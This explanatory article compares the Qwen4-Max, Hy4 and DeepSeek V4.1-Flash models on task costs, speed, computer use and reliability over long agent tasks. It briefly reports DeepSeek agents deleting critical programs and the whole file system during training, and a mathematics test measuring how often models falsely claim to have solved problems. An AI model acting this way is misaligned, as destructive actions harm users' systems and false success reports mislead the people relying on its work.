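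Much of Qwen4-Max's design resembles what the other two companies do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also uses indexers and a lookup table for short sequences. Tencent's model card, *Hy4 Preview*, describes four parallel residual streams and an indexer that selects 2,048 earlier tokens. Tencent says DeepSeek and the GLM models inspired the indexer's design. PyTorchKR points out that Alibaba cites neither DeepSeek's lookup table nor earlier work on parallel residuals, and that it has not published the formulas, so it is unclear how close the methods are. Even so, the three companies seem to have settled on similar ways of handling long texts. Their models differ more in how many parameters they use for each token. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion, Hy4 uses 49 billion and V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion.

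The cut from 95 to 71 billion removes about a quarter of the arithmetic per token and does not seem to have weakened the base model. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-Max needed 5 to 13% fewer bits than its predecessor to predict each byte of text in four subject areas. Better training data could have contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the architecture helped.

Doing a quarter less arithmetic also does not necessarily make the service a quarter cheaper to run. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 21 November (字母榜, *姚顺雨拒绝想太久*, 2026), a Tencent researcher argued that cutting active parameters may not let a data centre serve more requests. The researcher said that if the processors have spare computing capacity, it is better to use more parameters and get a more capable model. A user replied that on a personal machine with slow memory, every extra active parameter slows the model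 down, and the researcher agreed. Alibaba runs Qwen4-Max only in data centres, so the researcher's argument applies to it if something other than arithmetic, such as memory, is the bottleneck.

### What a Qwen4-Max task costs

The number of tokens the model writes depends mostly on training, and none of these changes to the network directly determines it. Alibaba measured token use with Work360, an internal test of professional work that covers 721 specialities, according to ifeng. Compared with Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max Preview used 24% fewer tokens per task at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 35% fewer at "high". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line coding tasks, it used up to 49% fewer.

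The average cost of a Work360 task fell further, by 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. Fewer tokens explain only part of this, so the average price per token must have fallen too. It fell by 50% if the model used 24% fewer tokens, or by 42% if it used 35% fewer.

This calculation assumes that Alibaba counted every billed token, including cached input, and that the costs and token counts come from the same runs. If the savings of 24 to 35% refer only to output tokens, the calculation is invalid.

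The result fits Alibaba's price list. Uncached input became 25% cheaper and cached input 70% cheaper. If output also became 25% cheaper and the mix of tokens stayed the same, a 42 to 50% fall in average cost means cached input made up 38 to 56% of the old bill. That share is plausible for an agent, since cached input was 37% of the cost of the invoice job at DeepSeek's August prices.

The cost per task fell less for customers in China. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports a drop from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, or 58%. On the same assumptions, the average price per token fell by only 35 to 45%. Dividing the costs in yuan by those in dollars gives 6.0 yuan to the dollar for the old costs and 6.7 for the new ones, which suggests that Alibaba cut its international prices more than its domestic ones.

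The testing company Artificial Analysis found a similar drop on its own tasks. 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, reported its results for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI:

| Average per task | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10.02 | $3.27 | −67% |
| Output tokens | 171,000 | 105,000 | −39% |

Qwen4-Max also scored higher than its predecessor on the company's index, so it did not save money by giving up early.

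*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) lists prices of $4.50 per million output tokens and $1.50 per million uncached input tokens. At that rate, 105,000 output tokens cost $0.47, or about 14% of the $3.27 total. The remaining $2.80 must have gone mostly to input. Generating 66,000 fewer output tokens saves only $0.30 at the new rate, so most of the $6.75 drop must have come from lower prices and less rereading of input.

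The same tests show that the output price can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Output from Qwen4-Max costs less than half as much as output from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to 一水. But a task cost $3.68 on Kimi and only 11% less on Qwen4-Max.

### Hy4 and excessive checking

Tencent listed two known faults in the model card for Hy4 preview: the model reasoned for longer than necessary on complex tasks, and it had "a tendency to over-verify its own work".

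Reinforcement learning can produce this habit of extra checking. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. An extra check sometimes catches an error and rarely causes one, so training tends to reinforce checking unless it also penalises length.

Opening each of the 40 invoices a second time would add 40 steps to the invoice job. The model would write 80% more and, by the formula above, read 8.9 million tokens instead of 2.95 million, about three times as many. If it had read the invoices correctly the first time, the worker would get the same chart.

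光子星球's *腾讯混元Hy4 preview首发实测* (2026), an early review, also noted delays from long reasoning. The reviewers gave the preview a trilogy of novels and a company's annual report, totaling about 930,000 tokens, and asked where one character mentions a certain idea and whether the report contains anything similar. The answer took about nine minutes and listed eight passages by chapter, which impressed the reviewers, who had expected to wait more than twenty minutes. Fifty such answers in a row would take about seven and a half hours, although caching would shorten the later ones.

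Tencent responded ten days after the launch. IT之家's *腾讯混元：Hy4 preview 模型升级，显著降低任务轮次及输入输出 Token 消耗* (2026) reported on 7 September that the model team and the WorkBuddy team had updated the preview to reduce long reasoning and excessive self-checking. According to the headline, the update significantly reduced the rounds per task and the tokens read and written. The reduction in rounds matters most here because each round triggers another rereading.

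In October, EconoTimes' *Tencent Sets Separate Goals for Hy4 and Hy4 Flash Models* (2026) reported that one of Tencent's stated aims for the finished Hy4 was more efficient reasoning. Tencent does not seem to have achieved this. When a Reddit user asked which behaviour had been hardest to improve after the initial training, the team answered "overthinking". It said that it had built the flagship for the highest possible intelligence and was working to shorten Hy4's reasoning, which still ran long.

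### Hy4 flash

Tencent released a smaller model, Hy4 flash, on 16 November, twelve days after Hy4. It has 224 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) describes it as a lower-cost model for everyday work such as research, slides and spreadsheets. At the Reddit session, the team recommended Hy4 flash for routine documents and presentations, and Hy4 for complex, multi-step software engineering.

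Tencent kept flash's reasoning short by first training it on worked solutions from the larger Hy4, a method called distillation, and then using reinforcement learning to control the length of its reasoning. Tencent says this halved the number of output tokens per task.

Hy4 flash is also quicker per token. 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy4 flash，单任务成本降至Hy4二十分之一* reports an output speed of more than 150 tokens a second and a KV cache a sixth the size of Hy4's. It also gives results from WorkIndex, Tencent's internal test based on typical WorkBuddy jobs. A task on flash cost a twentieth as much as on Hy4, a thirteenth as much as on Hy4 preview and an eighth as much as on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Flash's quality was clearly lower than Hy4's, with a score of 42.1 against 51.4, but slightly higher than the preview's.

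The eightfold cost gap with DeepSeek is surprising because the two companies' token prices are much closer than that. Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs* lists Hy4 flash at $0.070 per million tokens of uncached input, $0.281 for output and $0.003 for cached input. DeepSeek's off-peak rates are about twice as high for the first two and the same for the third, so they explain at most a factor of 2.1. V4.1-Flash would have had to use nearly four times as many tokens to account for the rest, or nearly twice as many if Tencent paid peak rates. Alternatively, Tencent's setup may have made poor use of DeepSeek's cache, which would quickly raise the bill. Tencent ran this test itself, on the kind of work it had trained its own model to do.

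The same ratios imply that a task on Hy4 cost about one and a half times as much as on Hy4 preview, and two and a half times as much as on V4.1-Flash. This doesn't prove that Hy4 used more tokens than the preview, because its token prices may have been higher. But any changes Tencent made to reduce excessive checking did not make the finished model's tasks cheaper in this test.

Costs also vary greatly with the kind of task. In a separate blind test, 85 Tencent employees rated the results of 259 WorkBuddy tasks, which cost an average of 0.26 yuan each on flash. EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026) reports that automated tasks cost about a seventh as much on flash, and that the same automated tasks cost about 24 times as much on Hy4 as on flash.

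One developer at the Reddit session had tested Flash on a private set of coding tasks built from mistakes AI models had made in earlier work. The developer said Flash was the first model to pass all of them and was faster than similar models. On the developer's own code, it seemed to reason more than the others but called tools far less often. This is only one user's experience, but it shows why short reasoning is not always best, since a model that reasons longer before each step may need fewer steps, and so less waiting and rereading.

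### How fast the models are

DeepSeek also says its October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, finishes tasks sooner and with shorter outputs. Its prices are unchanged, so using fewer tokens lowers the bill. Output makes up 42% of the invoice job's cost at DeepSeek's rates, so cutting output by a fifth would save about 8%, plus a little on rereading earlier output. In reporting Tencent's comparison, 钛媒体 names only "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash", so it is unclear whether the eightfold gap applies to the October version.

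Most of the speeds reported for these models come from their makers:

| Model | What was timed | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 preview | one question about 930,000 tokens of text | about 9 minutes | test by 光子星球 |
| Hy4 flash | output speed | over 150 tokens a second | Tencent |
| Hy4 flash | WorkBuddy task, from start to delivery | 6.7 minutes (median) | Tencent's blind test |
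| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | output speed | 300 to 500 tokens a second | claim relayed by Agent Community |
| Qwen4-Max | output speed, from 30 November | over 100 tokens a second | Alibaba |

Only the first row comes from an outside tester, and it measures something quite different from the other rows. The Qwen figure comes from DoNews' *阿里Qwen4-Max API输出速度提升至100+ tokens/s，价格不变* (2026), a machine-generated news item about a speed increase two weeks after the launch. Speeds also depend on how busy the servers are. In mid-November, TechNode reported that DeepSeek's users were hitting chat limits, which the service attributed to capacity constraints.

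If the figures are right, writing the 25,000 tokens of the invoice job would take a little over four minutes on Qwen4-Max, just under three on Hy4 flash, and 50 to 83 seconds on V4.1-Flash. This assumes all three write the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. Qwen4-Max averaged 105,000 output tokens per task in the Artificial Analysis tests, or 17.5 minutes of writing at 100 tokens a second. Qwen3.8-Max would have needed 28.5 minutes at the same speed, so Alibaba's reduction in tokens saves as much writing time as a 63% increase in output speed would.

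Alongside Qwen4-Max, Alibaba released Live Delivery, a plugin that lets the agent deliver a usable first version early and then improve it while the user comments. In one of Alibaba's examples, described by ifeng, the model delivered 14 successive versions of a physics website for schools. The user sees a first result sooner, but the final version may not arrive any faster, and every revision adds steps. The plugin should help most when the agent has misunderstood the request, because the user can notice early instead of after half an hour.

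### Paying for failed attempts

These costs are per attempt, and some attempts fail. If a model succeeds with probability p, an attempt costs c, and checking the result costs v, the expected cost of one good result is (c + v)/p, provided the worker notices every failure and starts again.

In this example, an attempt costs 0.26 yuan with Flash and 5.20 yuan, twenty times as much, with Hy4. Flash succeeds 80% of the time and Hy4 90%, both invented rates, and the worker's time costs 60 yuan an hour. If checking each attempt takes five minutes, a good result costs about 6.6 yuan with Flash and 11.3 with Hy4. If checking takes an hour, a good result costs about 75 yuan with Flash and 72 with Hy4. With these numbers, Hy4's higher success rate makes up for its higher price once the work takes long enough to check.

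## Computer use

In the invoice job, the harness had a tool for almost everything. But suppose last quarter's prices, which the worker needs to spot increases, exist only in the company's old accounting program. The program can't export data, and other software can't query it. A person would open its window and look up the prices one by one. An agent can do this too, but each lookup takes several steps, any of which can fail.

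### One lookup, step by step

The harness opens the program, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, whose image encoder turns it into tokens. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4.1-Flash's encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each block of nine squares into one token, so a token covers 42 by 42 pixels. An image of about 1344 by 1344 pixels, the largest it handles without shrinking, becomes 1,024 tokens, fewer than the 1,500 in a typical tool result from the invoice job.

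A screenshot of a 4K display shrinks to about 1792 by 1008 pixels at best, less than a quarter of its original pixel count, and an icon 24 pixels wide ends up 11 pixels wide. Small digits may become unreadable, and the model may guess at them instead of zooming in. This step can also fail simply because the window hasn't finished loading or the price is further down the list than the screenshot reaches.

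Next, the model has to find the search field and give its position, for example 412 pixels from the left and 188 from the top. Researchers call this grounding. The model can confuse two similar fields or pick the neighbouring row of a table. Even when the model's coordinates are correct, the harness can click in the wrong place if it shrank the screenshot to half its width and height and doesn't double the coordinates.

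The model also has to choose an action. Here it clicks the field, types "Lindner" and presses Enter. If the click misses, the letters go to whatever part of the window is active, and in some programs a single letter can trigger a command. Some actions are riskier than others. In accounting software, saving a draft entry is usually harmless, but posting it to the ledger may be permanent.

The harness carries out the action, waits a moment and takes a new screenshot. If it doesn't wait long enough, the screenshot shows the old screen, and the model may repeat a click that had already worked.

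Finally, the model has to check the effect of its actions. The search may bring up two companies called Lindner, and a model that checks only whether a price appeared may copy the wrong company's price. This wouldn't normally trigger an error message, because the program itself is working correctly.

This last step can matter more than clicking accurately. WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* (2026) reports that an earlier Alibaba model scored 79.0 on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of grounding. If a model hits the right control 79% of the time, detects every miss and does no harm when it misses, it needs about 1.3 clicks per hit. If it never detects a miss, it has less than a one-in-ten chance of getting ten clicks in a row right.

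### Commands and programming interfaces

An agent can often avoid the screen by typing commands, running a script, or calling an application programming interface (API), a set of operations in one program that other programs can use. If the accounting program stored its prices in a file the harness could read, one short script could fetch them for all 40 suppliers.

Doing the same work on the screen takes 160 passes through the loop, at four actions per supplier. If each pass takes five seconds, the lookups take more than 13 minutes. The script would also return exact text, with no digits to misread, and would usually produce an error message if it failed.

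Alibaba's showcase for Qwen4-Max relies heavily on tool calls. In a financial research example that ifeng describes, the model can call 90 specialist tools to produce an Excel workbook and a slide report. The tools use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In a drug-discovery example, the model made 454 tool calls to complete 3,239 computed evaluations.

A mistaken command can do more damage than a mistaken click usually does, because it can change thousands of files. DeepSeek reports that during training its agents deleted critical programs, broke system files and removed the whole file system. It ran them in isolated environments, but an office worker's computer may not be so well protected.

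Agents still need the screen for programs like the old accounting package, and it is also useful when the appearance of the result matters. An agent designing a chair in the 3D-modelling program Blender can check from a list of coordinates that the chair has four legs, but a picture makes it much easier to notice that one sticks through the seat.

Agents can combine scripting with visual feedback. Blender accepts Python scripts, so an agent can build a chair with a script, look at a picture of it and correct the script, all without clicking anything. A claim that a model "operates professional software" is therefore weak evidence that it could handle an accounting program that has to be operated by clicking.

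### What Tencent added to Hy4

Hy4 preview could not have done the lookup on its own because it had no vision, as Willison noted in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026). Tencent released the finished Hy4 almost ten weeks later, with image input and what it called its first computer-use capabilities.

*腾讯混元发布Hy4，首次引入视觉理解能力* (韦, 2026) reports that Tencent used more data and larger training runs for Hy4 than for the preview, and that the model can combine command lines and graphical interfaces within a task. This combination would suit a job split between ordinary files and an old accounting program, since the model could run a script for invoices and click only where it had to.

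According to Tencent's announcement, Hy4's special training covered CAD, the software engineers use to draw parts, as well as Blender. ifeng's *腾讯混元Hy4正式版亮相* (2026) adds the game engines Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot, and says Hy4 can carry out tasks that span several applications.

The announcement does not explain what this training consisted of. Developers have at least three options:

- They can record people using a program and train the model to predict each next action, which teaches normal use but includes few mistakes to recover from.
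- They can let the model practise in running copies of the program and reward it for finishing tasks. It then meets its own missed clicks and can learn to correct them.
- They can train it on scripts for the program, which may make it very good at Blender without improving its clicking at all.

Only the first two would help much with the accounting program, because it has no scripting interface.

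Tencent's announcement gives no score for operating a screen, but it does report gains in game development, where Tencent worked with professional developers from its own games division. Hy4 improved on the preview by 19.1% on the GameDev test and by 9.8% on GameLogic. Building a game takes a lot of programming, so these gains could come from better code rather than better use of the game engines' windows.

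The most detailed evidence from outside Tencent is *实测腾讯Hy4* (2026), a hands-on review by 爱范儿, a Chinese technology site with early access to the model. The reviewers gave Hy4 a video of a game and had it build a small, similar arena game. They also tested it on Blender modelling and on copying an existing app. Hy4 could repeatedly screenshot its work and use the images to make corrections, which is the checking step of the screen loop. But 爱范儿 found that complex workflows still took several rounds of interaction with the user.

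Tencent's announcement describes image tasks but does not mention video input, so WorkBuddy, in which the reviewers ran the model, may have turned the game video into a series of still pictures. These would be enough to show the layout of a game or the order of steps in a procedure, but would miss fast movement between one picture and the next.

### What V4.1-Flash learned to see

DeepSeek built its image encoder from scratch. It first trained the encoder to match 47 billion images with their captions, using versions of at most 224 by 224 pixels. It then trained the encoder at higher resolution on captions, charts and pictures of text. Finally, it connected the encoder to the language model and trained the two on 45 trillion tokens, of which about one in eight, or about 5.6 trillion, came from material that included images.

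This mixture included data for locating and pointing at things in images, the skill behind grounding. It also included "computer-use trajectories", which are step-by-step records of a person or program operating a computer. So DeepSeek did train V4.1-Flash on computer use, but it mentions these records only briefly and does not say how many it used.

During the later training that turned the model into an agent, DeepSeek seems to have put much more effort into teaching it to work through code and APIs than through a screen. DeepSeek describes two kinds of practice environment: coding projects in isolated containers, and simulated tools that reproduce the APIs of office and business software. A model trained on these tools learns, for example, what to send to an accounting system's API and how to interpret the reply. As DeepSeek describes them, neither environment requires the model to use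 a graphical interface.

DeepSeek's tests follow the same pattern. It ran the command-line version of Agents' Last Exam, a test of general agent work. In its three tests for "visual agents", the model answers questions about images and can use tools to inspect them. On Chartography, which uses complex professional charts, V4.1-Flash scored 78.9, compared with 68.1 for the open model Kimi K3 and 84.0 for Claude Opus 5. On BabyVision it scored 89.6, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol but below Opus 5. On ZeroBench it scored 49.0, between Kimi K3 and the two closed models. These results suggest that the model would read the accounting window well, but they don't show whether it would click in the right place or notice that a click had failed.

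RefCOCO, one of DeepSeek's tests of the base model, comes closer. The model gets a photograph and a description, such as "the man in the red shirt", and has to mark the matching object. V4.1-Flash got 86% right. People in photographs are usually much larger than toolbar icons, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model can find icons in a cramped window.

DeepSeek describes one use of screens in real work, in which the model can look at a picture of a web page or office document it has built and correct what it sees. The reviewers at 爱范儿 described Hy4 doing the same. This is useful for the supplier chart, where a picture would reveal overlapping labels, but the model can make all its corrections in code.

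### Qwen4-Max and the models before it

Qwen4-Max accepts images and video. Video could help with computer use because it shows what happens between two screenshots, such as a warning that appears for only a second. A worker could also record one supplier lookup in an accounting program and ask the agent to repeat it for 39 other suppliers. Alibaba's launch examples, as ifeng and DoNews report them, include no such demonstration.

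Alibaba already listed operating software among the uses of the preview, and its examples for the full model overlap considerably with Tencent's. DoNews mentions 3D modelling in Blender, game development in Unity and Unreal, and programming for the machines that cut car parts. In the last example, human work per part fell from about 475 minutes to 24. The saving is large if it holds in other factories, but it is unclear from the example how much of the work was done through a screen and how much through files and scripts.

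Alibaba was already working on agents that operate screens before this launch. It pitched Qwen3.7-Plus as a computer-use agent in June, and on 20 August it launched Qwen-UI-Agent, a separate model for operating phones, computers and websites. *阿里把AI扔进100台真机里“军训”，玩转各种屏幕* (陈, 2026) explains that Qwen-UI-Agent can use both simulated clicks and a command line, the same combination that Tencent later introduced in Hy4. According to its headline, Alibaba trained the model on 100 real devices.

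Alibaba also advertised computer use in its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. VentureBeat's *Qwen3.8-Max arrives with a bold claim* reports Alibaba's claim that the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 at computer use. Alibaba probably carried some of that training over to Qwen4-Max. But it also rebuilt the network, including the attention layers that would have to find a small detail among many old screenshots, so the new model needs to be tested separately.

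### Scores for operating a screen

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld. A model gets tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop, and a program checks the state of the machine at the end. According to gentic.news' *Qwen3-VL-235B*, the tasks involve files, spreadsheets, creative applications and system settings, and a July 2025 revision, OSWorld-Verified, fixed more than 300 faults in them. Scores from before the revision are therefore not comparable with later ones.

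The table lists the closest available figures for the three models, along with some related ones:

| Model | Test | Score | Step limit | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | none in Tencent's announcement | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, base model | RefCOCO (objects in photographs) | 86.0 | one step | DeepSeek |
| Qwen4-Max | none in the launch reports by ifeng and DoNews | – | – | – |
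| Qwen3.8-Max | OSWorld-Verified | "high", no figure | not given | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | ScreenSpot Pro (finding controls) | 79.0 | one step | not given |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | OSWorld-Verified | 66.7 | not given | not given |
| Holo3-35B-A3B (H Company) | OSWorld-Verified | 80.4 | not given | not given |
| Human experts | OSWorld-Verified | 72.4 | – | not given |

The three launches therefore include no common score for operating a screen. Using older Qwen models' scores in place of Qwen4-Max's wouldn't help, because there are no Tencent or DeepSeek scores to compare them with.

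Even the OSWorld-Verified scores in the table may not be comparable, because testers use different setups. They commonly set the step limit, the number of actions a model may take before the test ends, anywhere from 15 to 100. A higher limit gives a model more chances to recover from missed clicks. The harness also affects the score, and Qwen3-VL-235B's result depended on one built to help it. Some testers leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, which reduces the total from 369 to 361. If Holo3 scored 80.4% on the smaller set and would have failed all eight, its score on the full set would be 78.7%.

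OSWorld checks the final state of the machine, so a model may be able to complete some tasks without clicking if its harness offers a command line. In that case, a good score shows that the model can get work done on a computer, which is what most users want, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can operate a program that has only a graphical interface.

Going by its name, Holo3 has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, far fewer than any of the three models here, but gentic.news lists it above the human experts. A model evidently doesn't need to be large to operate a desktop if its developers train it specifically for that, so DeepSeek could probably add the skill to V4.1-Flash while keeping its active parameter count low.

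### Does computer use set Hy4 apart?

The claim is plausible when Hy4 is compared with V4.1-Flash. Tencent presents screen control as a main feature of Hy4 and trained the model on particular programs. DeepSeek included some computer-use records in V4.1-Flash's early training, but concentrated its later training and tests on code, commands and programming interfaces. Someone choosing between the two for the accounting program has good reason to try Hy4 first, even without a score.

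The claim is much weaker against Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had pitched a model for computer use five months before Hy4 came out, and launched a specialised one in August, when Tencent's flagship could not yet process images. Both companies also name Blender, Unity and Unreal in their launch material. Hy4 seems to have caught up with Alibaba in this area rather than overtaken it.

Tencent and Alibaba may differ in how they offer computer use. Tencent put it into its flagship, while Alibaba has a specialised model, Qwen-UI-Agent. Alibaba also advertised computer use for Qwen3.8-Max, so it doesn't seem to have limited the feature to the specialised model.

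A fair test would run all three models on OSWorld-Verified with the same harness and step limit, once with a command line and once without. If Hy4 led V4.1-Flash only without the command line, its lead would matter for old programs like the accounting package but little for work an agent can script. The office worker can run a smaller version of this test on a copy of the program, where a wrong click can't alter the ledger, by asking each model to look up ten prices already checked by hand.

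## Reliability over long tasks

The worker in the invoice job wants a chart that can go straight into a presentation. To produce it, an agent needs several abilities that people lump together as reliability, and a model can be good at some and poor at others.

Most people use "reliability" to mean finishing the task. If the task is to chart every supplier that raised its prices, a test of this kind of reliability checks only whether the finished chart includes them all with the right amounts.

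Reliability can also mean stating only supported facts. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, such as a made-up price for the blank scanned page. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that seems logically consistent but contradicts reality or departs from the context. Models can also make unsupported assumptions. If a model takes "this quarter" to mean January to March, but the company's financial year starts in February, the chart will cover the wrong months even if every price on it is real. An agent can make either mistake and still finish the job, because the faulty chart can look as complete as a correct one.

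Calling tools correctly is a narrower skill, in which the model has to name a tool that exists and fill in its settings in the right format. Mistakes in either are easy to count, and the public ranking Agent Arena tracks them. They are often harmless, because the harness returns an error message and the model tries again. A well-formed call that opens last year's folder by mistake is more dangerous, because it produces no error message.

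Finally, a reliable agent gives the same result on repeated runs. Language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws according to its own probabilities. Tencent's model card for Hy4 preview recommends 0.9, so two runs of the invoice job would soon take different steps. That does no harm if both produce the same chart. But suppose two models each get 90% of jobs right, and one fails only on scanned invoices while the other fails at random. The worker can learn not to give scans to the first model but can't predict when the second will fail, and the second would get a monthly chart right all twelve times in only 28% of years.

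Hy4's results can vary widely between attempts, as Tencent's test on 140 open mathematics problems shows. In December, ifeng reported that a single attempt succeeded 26.4% of the time, or on about 37 problems per round. Tencent published Hy4's reasoning for 52 problems it had solved, so it must have failed to solve some of them on other attempts. One was a 65-year-old geometry problem about whether X-ray data from two points are enough to identify a convex shape. Hy4 proved that they are not enough by constructing two different shapes with identical data, but it did so in only one of eight attempts. That success rate is enough for a mathematician who can check the proof, but an office worker who runs a job once has only that run's result.

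### How errors add up

If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and all of them must succeed, then the whole job succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

A model that succeeds at 99% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a failure, while one that succeeds at 99.9% has a 90% chance. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two models on a single step.

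Agents can do better than this if they notice their mistakes. Let e be the chance of an error in one step and c the share of errors that the agent catches. If it retries each caught error once, with the same chance of failing again, the chance that the step ends up wrong is

e′ = e(1 − c) + c·e²

The first term covers errors that the agent misses, and the second covers retries that fail. Over 100 steps, this gives:

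| Errors caught and retried | Job succeeds, at 99% per step | Job succeeds, at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 90% |
| half | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 98% | 99.9% |

A model that makes ten times as many errors but catches nine out of ten is about as dependable as one that never checks.

The timing of checks also matters. Suppose an agent has a 100-step job, gets each step right 99% of the time, and checks its work perfectly. If it checks only at the end and starts again whenever it finds a mistake, it will need 273 steps on average. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only those ten, it will need about 111.

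Retrying helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. If half of all errors recur on every retry, as when a tool can't read a scan, an agent that notices every error but never tries another method still completes only about 60% of the jobs. A model may also miss its own mistake because it misreads the same digit twice. Some errors, such as a wrong entry posted to the ledger, are permanent by the time anyone notices them.

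The formula also unrealistically assumes that errors are independent, when in fact they cluster in difficult jobs. If half of all jobs are so easy that no step ever fails, and steps in the other half succeed 98% of the time, the average is still 99% per step, but 57% of the jobs succeed rather than the 37% the formula gives. Even an accurate average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how many charts will come out right.

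### Hy4 against its preview

When it launched Hy4, Tencent reported that the model's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.95% in the preview to 7.2%, and that the rate of errors caused by unsupported assumptions had fallen from 23.1% to 5.6%.

In its announcement, Tencent calls the tests "internal evaluations" but does not say how many questions they used, where the questions came from or who judged the answers. It gives the figures directly after describing improvements to Hy4's search for finance and other office tasks, which covered finding current information, combining sources and checking that facts agree. The tests may therefore have covered questions whose answers the model could look up.

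It also does not explain what the percentages count. Suppose the worker's chart needs 40 prices and reading invoices is as hard as the test. If 7.2% is the share of tasks with at least one invented fact, about 93% of charts would contain no invented prices. If it is the share of individual facts that are invented, only 5% of charts would contain none. The preview would do worse in either case, but the worker could use Hy4's chart without checking every price only in the first case.

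The figures for Hy3, the previous generation, give another reason for caution. ifeng's *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布* (2026) reported in July that Hy3's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.5% in its preview to 5.4% in the finished model. If the Hy3 and Hy4 figures are comparable, Hy4 invents facts more often than Hy3, but Tencent may well have switched to a harder test in between. Tencent also chose the preview as the comparison both times, and a preview with known faults is easy to improve on.

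Hy4 may also have improved partly by doing more work per task. In Tencent's WorkIndex test, a task on Hy4 cost about 1.5 times as much as on the preview. Caijing's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型 Hy4* (2026) reports that Tencent kept token prices the same, so Hy4 probably read or wrote more tokens. Extra searching and checking would explain both the lower error rates and the higher cost, but longer, unproductive reasoning would also raise the cost.

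The mathematics test is more informative because it measures how often a model reports success when it has failed. Of the solutions Hy4 reported finding, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Hy4 had not solved a problem, it reported this 95.7% of the time. So out of 100 attempts, it produced about 26 correct solutions, wrongly reported success about three times, and reported failure in the rest.

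This kind of honesty is valuable in an agent because a worker can rerun a job that the agent reports as unfinished, while a wrong chart presented as finished may go straight into a presentation. But Tencent ran this test too, and it used mathematical proofs, which are very different from invoices. V4.1-Flash and Qwen4-Max also took part, but ifeng's report does not include their rates of false claims. Finance professionals compared Hy4 with DeepSeek's model in a blind test, but they scored overall performance rather than invented facts.

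### What the harness contributes

A model's reliability also depends on the software around it. Each model writes tool calls in a format it learned in training, and the serving software needs a matching parser to find them in the text. In its model card for the Hy4 preview, Tencent tells operators who use vLLM to select a parser called "hy_v4". With the wrong parser, the software can treat a valid call as an ordinary reply and end the agent's loop without running the call.

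The wording of tool results also affects reliability. If the harness returns an empty page for a scanned invoice, the model has to work out what went wrong, whereas a note that the file contains only an image makes the next step obvious. A tool that reads a whole folder at once can replace 40 separate calls, which leaves fewer chances for error. The harness can also compare the invoice total with the ledger, or copy the files before a risky command. Ordinary code performs these steps every time, but a model might skip them.

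*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, cites two papers that study these effects directly. Harness-Bench evaluates harnesses across different models and realistic workflows. The other paper, according to its title, makes agents 90% cheaper by automatically adapting the harness to smaller models.

Comparing the models themselves requires keeping the harness the same. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ran 27 models on 191 tasks in the open-source harness OpenCode. They turned off its built-in tools and gave every model the same 27 replacements. For each task, people mapped the facts and intermediate results that an agent might need. The researchers could then see which steps contributed something new and which were repeated, redundant or unsuccessful.

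In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both found the right answer. Sol took three steps and V4.1-Flash took 15, but only two steps in each run produced new evidence. If every step had to succeed and each had a 99% chance, the three-step run would succeed 97% of the time and the 15-step run 86%. The real gap is probably smaller, because a repeated step, such as reopening a file, rarely spoils a result. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it isn't evidence that V4.1-Flash usually works this way.

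Liu and colleagues also found that models from the same company tend to use similar combinations of tools on tasks they both solve. This suggests that training gives models lasting habits. A company that trains a model in its own harness can fit those habits to that harness, but the model may then do worse in one with different tools.

### WorkBuddy and the other companies' harnesses

Tencent has pursued this fit most openly. According to Caixin's *腾讯发布新模型混元Hy4 首次引入视觉理解能力* (2026), Tencent kept working to design its models and products more closely together after WorkBuddy took an early lead among office agents. In-house experts, such as software engineers and finance analysts, helped build training data based on their own work. For finance alone, Tencent used thousands of simulated workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks.

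WorkBuddy also gives Hy4 access to chats, emails, documents, calendars and meetings in WeCom, Tencent's messaging app for companies. This could reduce unsupported assumptions without any change to the model, because the agent could, for example, find the finance department's email about when the financial year starts instead of guessing.

Tencent reported that Hy4 had an average score of 83.18 and a pass rate of 96.15% in WorkBuddy, and came first in nine of twelve scenarios "within the mainland Chinese market". That phrase suggests that the comparison covered only models available in mainland China, which would exclude those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tencent did not name the competing models or define a pass.

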